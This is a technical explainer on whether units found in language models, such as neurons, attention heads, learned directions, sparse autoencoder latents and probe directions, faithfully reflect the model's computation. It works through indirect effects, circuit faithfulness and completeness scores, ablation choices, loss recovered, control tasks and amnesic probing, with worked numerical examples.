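# Faithfulness of interpretability units found by external modules

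## What is a mediator, and which ones belong to the model itself?

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by studying the computation inside it. A researcher picks out units in the network, works out what each one responds to, and tests whether it carries the effect of an input through to the output. Some units, such as layers and neurons, are part of the network itself. Others come from a second model that the researcher trains on the network's internal numbers. These units are often easier to understand, but the second model picks up structure from its own training as well as from the network, and it can be hard to tell the two apart.

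### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the original plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and usually credit this view of the transformer to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

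A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then uses these weights to add a mixture of information from those tokens to the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a common test subject, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all.

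The other part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function σ to each number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, a layer that receives the vector h computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

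output = h′ + W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

Each entry of σ(W₁h′ + b₁) is a neuron, and its value on a given input is the neuron's activation.

The neurons are special axes because σ acts on each one separately, so mixing them together would change what the MLP computes. The residual stream's coordinates are not special in this way. If we rotated the whole stream and undid the rotation in every matrix that takes the stream as input, the coordinates would change but the network's outputs would be exactly the same. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call axes like the MLP's a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them. Many other authors use "neuron" for any coordinate of any activation vector, which hides the difference.

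### Mediators and the indirect effect

The word "mediator" comes from causal inference. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. Part of the drug's effect on health is then direct, and part runs through the aspirin, which is the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language models. The input corresponds to the drug, the output corresponds to the patient's health, and any component in between can be a mediator. Networks are easier to study this way than patients are, because a researcher can run the same sentence twice and change one component the second time, while no doctor can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

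The usual measure is the indirect effect. The researcher chooses a number m that summarises the output, runs the network on an input x, and records m while the mediator z has its natural value z₁. The second run uses the same x, but the researcher overwrites z with another value, z₂. Then

IE = m(x with z = z₁) − m(x with do(z = z₂))

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has imposed. The formula takes this form in Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey that sorts the field's work by the kind of mediator each study uses. Other papers subtract in the opposite order or divide by a baseline, so the sign of a published effect means little until one has checked the convention.

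In an example from Vig and colleagues, a model given "The nurse said that" put a probability of 22.4% on "she" and 3.1% on "he". With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. Let m be the probability of "she" minus that of "he", in percentage points (Vig and colleagues used a ratio instead). It is 19.3 for the nurse and −29.1 for the man, so the total effect of changing the word is 48.4 points. Suppose a researcher then runs the nurse sentence while holding one attention head at the value it takes in the man sentence, and gets 18.0% for "she" and 6.0% for "he" (these two figures are invented). Then m is 12.0, and the head's indirect effect is 19.3 − 12.0 = 7.3 points, about 15% of the total.

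The answer depends on the choice of z₂. Patching, which uses a value from a second input, as here, picks out components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Ablation, which sets the component to zero or to its average, picks out any component that the output depends on. The revised version of *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may make the network worse at choosing between "is" and "are" in a sentence about a dog, but we learn nothing general from the neuron about how the network handles grammar.

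### Testing every candidate

GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so Vig and colleagues could measure the indirect effect of each one. They used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. A few heads, mostly in the middle layers, had much larger indirect effects than the rest. Intervening on ten heads together matched the effect of intervening on all 144. A randomly initialised network showed no such pattern.

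This is exhaustive search, which requires no training and no theory of how the network does the task, only a finite list of candidates. It takes at least one run of the network per candidate, which is manageable for heads but demanding for the neurons of a large model. Testing every set of components is infeasible, since 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Vig and colleagues therefore built up their sets greedily, adding at each step the head that raised the effect most, though this can miss the best combination. A faster approximation multiplies the slope of m with respect to each activation by the intended change in that activation. This estimates every indirect effect with one forward and one backward pass, but it is accurate only to the extent that the network's behaviour is close to linear near the starting point.

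Whole layers are the easiest candidate mediators to list and the least informative. All the information that reaches the output must pass through the residual stream, so replacing the entire stream at one depth with its value from another input has the same effect as replacing the input. The indirect effect therefore equals the total effect at every layer, so measuring it doesn't show how the network produced its output.

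### Why researchers looked beyond neurons

A neuron would be an ideal unit if it responded to only one thing, but many seem to respond to several. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that changing the neuron's activation must also affect behaviour connected with more than one of the concepts. A researcher who finds a large indirect effect in such a neuron knows where to look, but not which of the neuron's roles produced the effect.

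The standard explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by assigning each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. In n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like weak activity in several others. This interference is low if each feature is rarely active.

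Elhage, Hume and their co-authors produced the effect in a small network trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon lie 72° apart, so a feature active at strength 1 registers at 0.31 on each of its neighbours and at −0.81 on each of the other two. A nonlinear function can set the negative readings to zero and cut off small positive ones. Each of the two coordinates responds to at least four of the five features however the pentagon is rotated, so polysemanticity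 is unavoidable.

Superposition has been demonstrated in a toy model, but the researchers who built it called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it because, as Barez and colleagues point out, they can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Researchers also disagree about how hard neurons are to work with. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned features meant to replace them.

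### From neurons to directions

If a network does keep a concept along a slanted direction, the direction is the mediator to test. Mueller and colleagues write it as

d = α·aᵢ + β·aⱼ + … + b

where aᵢ and aⱼ are activations and b is an optional constant. The activations vary with the input, while α and β stay fixed. The activations are also the only part of the formula that the network computes. The coefficients have to come from somewhere else.

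For example, suppose that the later layers compute m = 3a₁ + 4a₂ from the activations of two neurons. Input x produces the activations (2, 1), so m = 10. Input x′ produces (1, 3), so m = 15. By the formula above, the effect of the whole change is 10 − 15 = −5. Patching the first neuron alone gives (1, 1) and m = 7, an indirect effect of 3. Patching the second alone gives (2, 3) and m = 18, an indirect effect of −8. Both neurons affect m, but in opposite directions, and neither accounts for the −5 by itself.

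The direction d = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ has the value 2 on x and 3 on x′. To patch it, the researcher moves the activations along the direction until d reaches 3, leaving the perpendicular part unchanged. This gives activations of (2.6, 1.8) and m = 15. The indirect effect is −5, so this direction mediates the entire effect.

In the toy example, we can read the coefficients 0.6 and 0.8 off the later layers, whose weights, 3 and 4, are in the same ratio. In a real network, the later layers are a long nonlinear computation and there are infinitely many possible directions, so exhaustive search is impossible. An optimiser has to find the coefficients, and it may well find different ones. For example, the direction e = 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂ has value 1 on x and −1 on x′, a gap twice as wide as the one along d. A classifier that only had to tell the two inputs apart would therefore do better with e. Yet patching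 e gives (0.4, 2.2) and m = 10, so its indirect effect is exactly zero. The direction e is present in the activations, in the sense that its value differs between the inputs, but this network does not use it.

Some directions can be found without an optimiser. For example, a researcher can take the difference between the mean activations over two sets of inputs. But the researcher also chooses those inputs, and that choice determines the direction's coefficients.

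### What belongs to the model

The main distinction in the survey by Mueller and colleagues is between units native to the model and units that a researcher learns through a separate module. Their classification, slightly condensed, runs from coarse to fine.

| Unit | Usual way to find it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full layer, or the output of its attention or MLP part | Test each one | Too coarse to explain a behaviour |
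| Single neuron or attention head | Test each one | Often polysemantic |
| Set of neurons or heads | Greedy search, or a learned mask | Too many possible sets; members still polysemantic |
| Direction or subspace not aligned with neurons | Train a module | Infinitely many candidates; may not be faithful |

The third row is a borderline case because the members of the set are native, but their grouping is not if a trained mask selected them.

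The 2024 preprint and the journal version, published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, draw the same distinction, but the journal version argues it more strongly. The preprint warned of confounds in directions from random optimisation and manual effort. The journal version adds that directions are likely to be less faithful than neurons and heads, because finding them takes optimisation, and that a learned subspace could in theory contain concepts the model never had. By contrast, it describes layers and neurons as faithful to the model's computations "by definition".

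That phrase is true in the limited sense that the network itself computes a neuron's activation, though a researcher's description of the neuron may still be wrong. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that networks naturally divide into architectural components. They argue that heads, like neurons, are polysemantic and that some representations seem to spread over several layers. On this view, neurons and heads are parts of an architecture that engineers designed, and the algorithm learned in training may divide differently. The coordinates of the residual stream are the clearest example, because they are native in the survey's sense but could be rotated into others without changing the network's outputs.

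### What a module brings with it

External modules come in several kinds. A probe is a classifier that learns to predict a concept, such as whether a noun is plural, from the network's activations. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the activation space such that swapping some of the rotated coordinates between two inputs changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. A learned mask selects a set of neurons or attention heads. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few entries, called latents, in a large dictionary of directions. A transcoder is similar but learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. An explainer is a language model, often a copy of the one under study, that researchers train to describe activations in words.

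Probes and alignment search need someone to name the concept first, and people can guess wrong. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a transformer trained on the board game Othello. One team looked for a representation of black and white pieces, but a later team found that the network tracked "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", with the two roles switching every turn. SAEs don't require anyone to name a concept in advance, which is much of their appeal, but they still have to be trained.

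Every trained module has parameters, training data and an objective of its own, and structure can enter through any of them. Start with the parameters. Suppose that a layer's activations encode two digits separately and that the network never adds them. A probe with enough parameters can still learn to report whether their sum is even, and the addition will have happened in the probe. The data matter too. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on the concept of refusing a harmful request: SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good latent for it, while SAEs trained on text in chat format did. As for the objective, a basic SAE minimises

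‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the activation vector, ĥ the reconstruction and z the list of latent activations. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few latents. The researcher sets λ, the exchange rate between them, and nothing in the network fixes what it should be.

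## What would show that a unit is faithful?

A trained module returns units whether or not the network uses them. People may find an SAE's latents easy to label whatever sparsity coefficient λ the researcher chose, so a good label doesn't show that the network uses the latent. A low training loss doesn't show this either. Evidence has to come from tests on the network itself, and researchers use "faithful" for success on several quite different tests.

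### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They worry, for example, that a judge could receive a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made that prediction.

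An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a model's input. When the model is right, the system highlights random content words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users trust the better-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. People also can't judge faithfulness by inspection, because they would already have to know how the model works, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Similarly, if an SAE latent responds only to sentences about bridges, the label "bridges" may describe the latent perfectly without showing that the network uses it.

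Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the explanation doesn't match the model. They propose grading faithfulness by degree instead, for particular models, tasks and inputs.

### Five claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim is that someone can read a concept from the unit. This means that a decoder predicts the concept's value f better with the unit's activation than without it. For numerical concepts a common measure is

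R² = 1 − E[(f − f̂)²] / Var(f)

where f̂ is the decoder's prediction. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the mean scores 0. Now imagine a neuron that fires on French text and on nothing else, but whose outgoing weights are all zero. A decoder can read "French" from it perfectly, yet setting the neuron to any value at all leaves the output unchanged.

A researcher who changes the output by changing the unit has shown an indirect effect. This is a stronger claim, but it is easy to support if the researcher can choose the size of the change. Suppose a network's logit for the right name is 4.0 higher than its logit for the wrong one. (A logit is a token's raw score before conversion to a probability, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.) One neuron normally contributes 0.1 to this difference. If its effect is linear,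 forcing it to fifty times its usual activation raises the difference to 8.9. But removing the neuron only lowers the difference to 3.9, so it has little effect on the network's normal output.

The third claim is about what the network relies on. A set of units is sufficient for a behaviour if ablating everything else leaves the behaviour intact, and necessary if ablating the set removes the behaviour. Researchers call a set proposed in this way a circuit, and often include the connections between its units.

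A circuit can pass both tests and still reproduce the network's output poorly. Suppose the full network gives "Mary" a probability of 80% and "John" 1.5%, while the circuit alone gives "Mary" 8%, "John" 0.15% and "the" most of the rest. The circuit would then write "the" where the full network would write "Mary". But the ratio between the two names is unchanged, so the logit difference is too. If ablating the circuit also removes this difference, the circuit is sufficient and necessary by this measure.

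To establish that a substitute behaves like the network, one has to compare more than two tokens. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

where the sum runs over all tokens t, p is the network's distribution and q the substitute's. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example it is at least 1.6, however the remaining probability is divided among the other words.

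The strongest claim is that the substitute works by the same steps as the network. Suppose a network adds three numbers by computing a + b and then adding c, while its substitute computes b + c and then adds a. They agree on every input. Given 2, 7 and 5, both return 14, but if a researcher overwrites the first partial sum with 0, the network returns 5 and the substitute returns 2. Only an intervention inside both systems, such as swapping the intermediate value between two inputs, can expose the difference. A transcoder that replaces a layer can likewise match the layer's outputs while computing them by different steps.

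Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a similar scale with six levels. At the top level, an account of the features has to predict the results of interventions it wasn't fitted to. They add a level for identification, which means recovering the network's own feature directions up to order, sign and scale, and they rank substitution below intervention on a single feature. They also deny that each level implies the next. For instance, a perfect copy of a network behaves like the network and works by the same steps, but it may contain no units that anyone can interpret.

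### Scoring a circuit

Most studies of circuits measure sufficiency with a normalised score:

score = (m(units kept) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

Here m is a number that summarises the output, averaged over inputs. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model, 3.3 when only the circuit's units keep their natural activations, and 0.5 when the researcher ablates every candidate unit. The score is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8.

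Some studies leave out the baseline and would report 3.3 / 4.0, or 0.825. This is close to the normalised score here only because the baseline is low. If the logit difference were 3.0 with everything ablated, the normalised score would be 0.3, but the simple ratio would still be 0.825.

The best-known figure of this kind comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which two people appear and one then gives something to the other. In this task, known as indirect object identification, the network has to produce the name that hasn't been repeated. On average, the full network scored the right name 3.56 higher than the repeated one. The margin for the paper's circuit of attention heads was 0.46 smaller, which is 87% of the full network's margin (without subtracting a baseline).

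Faithfulness scores can also exceed 1, because networks contain units that work against the correct answer. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three models that learn arbitrary labels for sentences from examples in the prompt. About two dozen attention heads suppress whichever label came last, and removing them nearly triples the model's preference for the correct label. A circuit that omits such heads may outperform the full network.

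Mueller and colleagues record two conflicting uses of "faithfulness". Some researchers want a circuit to capture all of the model's behaviour, including the parts that hurt performance, while others want only the components that produce good performance. A score of 1.3 is as bad as 0.7 in the first sense but good in the second. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) defends the second sense because the original definition was about whether the circuit can do the task. But a researcher who wants to know why a model makes mistakes needs the first, since the units that hurt performance may explain them.

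### Completeness, minimality and generalisation

Suppose a network has two separate routes to the right answer, and either is enough. A circuit containing only one of them scores 1, although half the mechanism is missing. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they ablated the three heads that copy the correct name to the output. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

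They therefore required circuits to be complete as well. If F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the full model, then

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small for every subset K of the circuit, where ∖K means "with K ablated". In the two-route example, let K be the whole circuit. The circuit then has nothing left, but the network still succeeds by its other route, so the gap is large. Nobody can test every subset of a circuit this size, so Wang and colleagues sampled. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full logit difference. Their circuit thus does well on sufficiency and fails badly on completeness in the worst case.

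A version that takes less compute tests only the case where K is the entire circuit. The researcher ablates the circuit, leaves everything else alone and computes the normalised score, which should be 0. If the logit difference in the earlier example falls to 1.2, the score is (1.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.2. Arora and colleagues use this version. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a related measure for neuron circuits on 16 prompts. With 20 neurons each, 14 circuits reached at least 95% on sufficiency, but ablating the circuit cut the answer's probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases, again probably because of redundancy.

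Ablating any large set of units does some damage, so necessity needs a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use a random set outside the circuit, matched in size and in the types of unit:

necessity = (accuracy with control ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

Across five models and six tasks, circuits of heads and whole MLPs were clearly necessary for most tasks but hardly specific to them. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did, or by 5.4 points more with a second method of finding circuits. Much of each circuit consisted of components that the model needs for tasks in general. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up less than 5% of the circuit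 for any one example.

Minimality means that a circuit contains nothing superfluous. It isn't enough to remove each unit v and see whether performance drops, since in a circuit with two redundant routes it never would. Wang and colleagues instead look for some set K of other units such that, once K is gone, removing v makes a large difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

In the two-route example, K would be the route that doesn't contain v.

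Generalisation means that the circuit also accounts for inputs that the researcher didn't use to find it. These may be new prompts of the same kind or prompts of a different kind, and Gao and Gao tried both. They confirmed every set of heads on a fresh sample of the same kind. They also tested a formula for how much certain heads attend to the examples in a prompt. The formula was fitted on prompts with twelve examples, and it correctly predicted attention on prompts with one example per label but failed on longer prompts. Results can be hard to interpret when the circuit already did poorly on the original kind of input. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one circuit from name-completion sentences with two people scored −0.62 on sentences with three, but it had scored only 0.07 on sentences with two.

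### What replaces an ablated unit

All these measures depend on whether the researcher replaces the activations with zero, their mean, or values from another input. Researchers who study circuits often call the last method resampling, which is another name for patching.

Suppose a unit has the value 5 on every prompt in a task because it signals to later layers that a name comes next. Setting it to zero removes that information and the network fails, so the unit appears to belong to the circuit. Mean ablation and resampling both replace the 5 with another 5, so nothing changes and the unit appears irrelevant. Both results are correct, because zero ablation tests whether the unit matters to the task as a whole, while the other two test whether it matters to the differences between prompts.

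In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show that whether a connection belongs to a circuit can depend on the ablation method. They use a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input, so it belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Earlier researchers had judged automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods used resampling. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both the search and the reference circuit, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

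They also rescored the name-completion circuit from GPT-2. Its original score of 87% came from mean ablation of heads at particular token positions. Ablating connections instead of heads gave a median well above 100%, resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and some combinations of choices gave scores below zero. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave higher scores than averaging first. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of such choices. Scores of 0.87 in one paper and 0.80 in another are therefore comparable only if the methods match.

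No default ablation method has since solved the problem. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation but acknowledges that it can push a model into states that don't normally occur. For example, if a unit is always either −1 or +1, its mean is close to 0, a value the later layers never receive. The researchers also tried one of the two conditions of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. That condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. A practical precaution is to repeat the experiment with a different ablation. Li and Subramani used zero ablation first, then mean ablation, and their conclusions held.

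### Loss recovered

The choice of baseline matters even more for the usual measure of SAE quality. To compute it, researchers replace an activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, let the network continue, and measure the loss L, which is the average of −log(probability given to the actual next token). Then

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

where L_zero is the loss after setting the activation vector to zero. As *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, an SAE that always outputs zero scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%.

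Setting the residual stream to zero raises a language model's loss so much that even poor reconstructions score well by comparison. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the loss with zeros is 11.0. An SAE that recovers 95% of the difference leaves a loss of 3.4. This increase of 0.4 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token falls by a third. For an MLP layer whose removal raises the loss by only 0.2, the same 95% would mean an increase of 0.01.

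Real SAEs show the same problem. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They recommend reporting this compute figure instead of loss recovered.

We would learn little about the latents even from perfect recovery. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation with one latent at a time, by having a separate latent for each possible vector. Its reconstructions would preserve the network's behavior exactly, but its latents would explain nothing. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) therefore regard a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient.

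### Retraining and null models

A trained module's units may depend on its random starting values or its training sample, so one should retrain the module with these changed and check whether the same units reappear.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for the model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They paired each SAE's latents one-to-one with those of the reference and counted a pair as the same only if the cosine similarity was above 0.7 for both the direction that detects the latent and the direction that writes it back. For one type of SAE, 2% of latents passed after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although the reconstruction scores were already close to the reference. Looser matching can mislead, since in another type of SAE a latent for medical words was paired with one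 for mathematical expressions and code. Because the SAEs were trained on different amounts of data, these figures don't show how much the latents would change if the same training were repeated.

Retraining alone can't show whether a unit is faithful, because a bias in the training objective will produce the same artefact every time. Conversely, if a network has more features than the dictionary has room for, two SAEs might find different subsets of the real features.

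The other check is a null model, a control in which there is nothing real to find. For circuits, the usual null is a random set of the same size. This comparison can change a conclusion. Gao and Gao found that ablating six heads they had named as writers of information had no more effect than ablating six random heads from the same layers, so they attribute the writing to a larger population. But random sets are often easy to beat. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits beat all 100 of their random counterparts, as one would expect from almost any search that selects units for their effects.

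A trained module needs a stricter null than random units, because training gives it an advantage they lack. The researcher can train the same kind of module on a randomly initialised network, or freeze part of the module at random values and train the rest. Shi and colleagues cite experiments of the second kind, in which SAEs whose directions stayed very close to their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard tests. If a module scores 0.80 and its null scores 0.75, most of the 0.80 is not evidence that the module has found the network's own units.

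## If a probe can read a concept in a layer, does the model use it?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of a language model represents the tense of a sentence. The researcher runs several thousand sentences through the model, saves the layer's activation vector h for each one, and labels it 1 if the main verb is in the past tense and 0 if not. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

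where σ is here the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that p comes close to the labels, while the model itself stays frozen. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences. A non-linear probe puts a small neural network in place of w·h + b, so it can find a concept that doesn't lie along any single direction.

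High accuracy doesn't show that the model uses tense. The probe may be predicting tense from something else in the activations, such as which verb the sentence contains. Or the activations may encode tense, but the later layers may not use it, just as they didn't use the direction e in the toy example with two neurons.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their real task was to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Nothing about the language predicts these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are their results, in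 percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random tags, so its extra capacity mostly helped it memorise. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4), perhaps because a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

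*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best way to solve a control task is to memorise each word's tag, which isn't enough for real language because a word's tag can depend on the sentence. "Love", for example, can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same tag in the control task. A low control score therefore rules out memorising, but the probe might still be doing other computation of its own.

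A selective probe may also read something that the model never learned. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight language models text descriptions of technical drawings. Linear probes identified the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, with a macro-F1 of 0.68 to 0.72, where chance was 0.125. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and counts every class equally.) Selectivity against shuffled labels was high, at 0.56 to 0.60. But probes on networks with random weights scored only about 0.2 lower than probes on the trained models. When probes classified whole drawings as having too few, enough or too many constraints, they scored 0.68 to 0.69 on random networks and 0.72 to 0.74 on trained ones. A random network still passes on information about its input, and a probe can learn the task from that information. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity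 as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That may be true, but a comparison with a random network is needed to show whether training put it there.

Sometimes a probe's labels coincide with other properties of the data. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes on Qwen3-14B that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance once they removed whatever the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length could predict. They conclude that the probes had detected the format of the task. However, each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the benchmark's identity also removed the label, and accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented kinds of reasoning perfectly. It is safer to conclude that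 data of this sort can't show whether a probe detects reasoning or format.

### Concepts the model doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes could still distinguish past from present tense with up to 83% accuracy, about the same as for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, it fell to 61–63%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

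They also built an artificial task in which a network only had to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. This didn't affect the answer, but a probe could still detect the letter well above chance. Larger networks retained more of this irrelevant information.

A poor probe score also doesn't show that a location is unimportant to the model. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the positions of the objects, but patching those positions had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, patching them did change the answer, although the probe could read the count only weakly. This may be because each position holds local evidence that attention hasn't yet combined.

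Liang and colleagues found that when models had to name the relation between two shapes, they scored between 0.03 and 0.34, while probes scored about 0.7 on the same pairs. Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 examples improved their answers substantially. The original prompt asked for one of eight labels in a code-like format and gave no examples, so the format may partly explain the low scores. The scores show that the information the probes read didn't reach this particular answer, but the models might use it elsewhere.

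### Removing the concept

A more direct test is to remove the concept and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from *Null It Out* (2020). For a yes-or-no concept, the researcher trains a linear probe, scales its weight vector w to length 1, and removes that direction from every activation vector:

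h′ = h − (h·w)w

The researcher then trains a new probe on h′, removes its direction as well, and continues until no linear probe beats guessing the commonest label. The rest of the model runs on what remains. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. BERT originally predicted 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the word itself was visible in the input. All figures are percentages:

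| Concept | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Words correct, concept removed | Words correct, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
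| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes read phrase boundaries well, but removing the boundaries did not hurt the model's performance. Probes were least accurate on grammatical relations, yet removing those had the largest effect. Across the six concepts, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample. The results also depend on the task. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. Since the boundaries were removed at the last layer, earlier layers may already have used them.

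Many studies remove only the one direction that their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why this isn't enough to remove the concept. Suppose the activations store a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), so y is still available. The model fails if its later layers read the first coordinate but is unharmed if they read the second.

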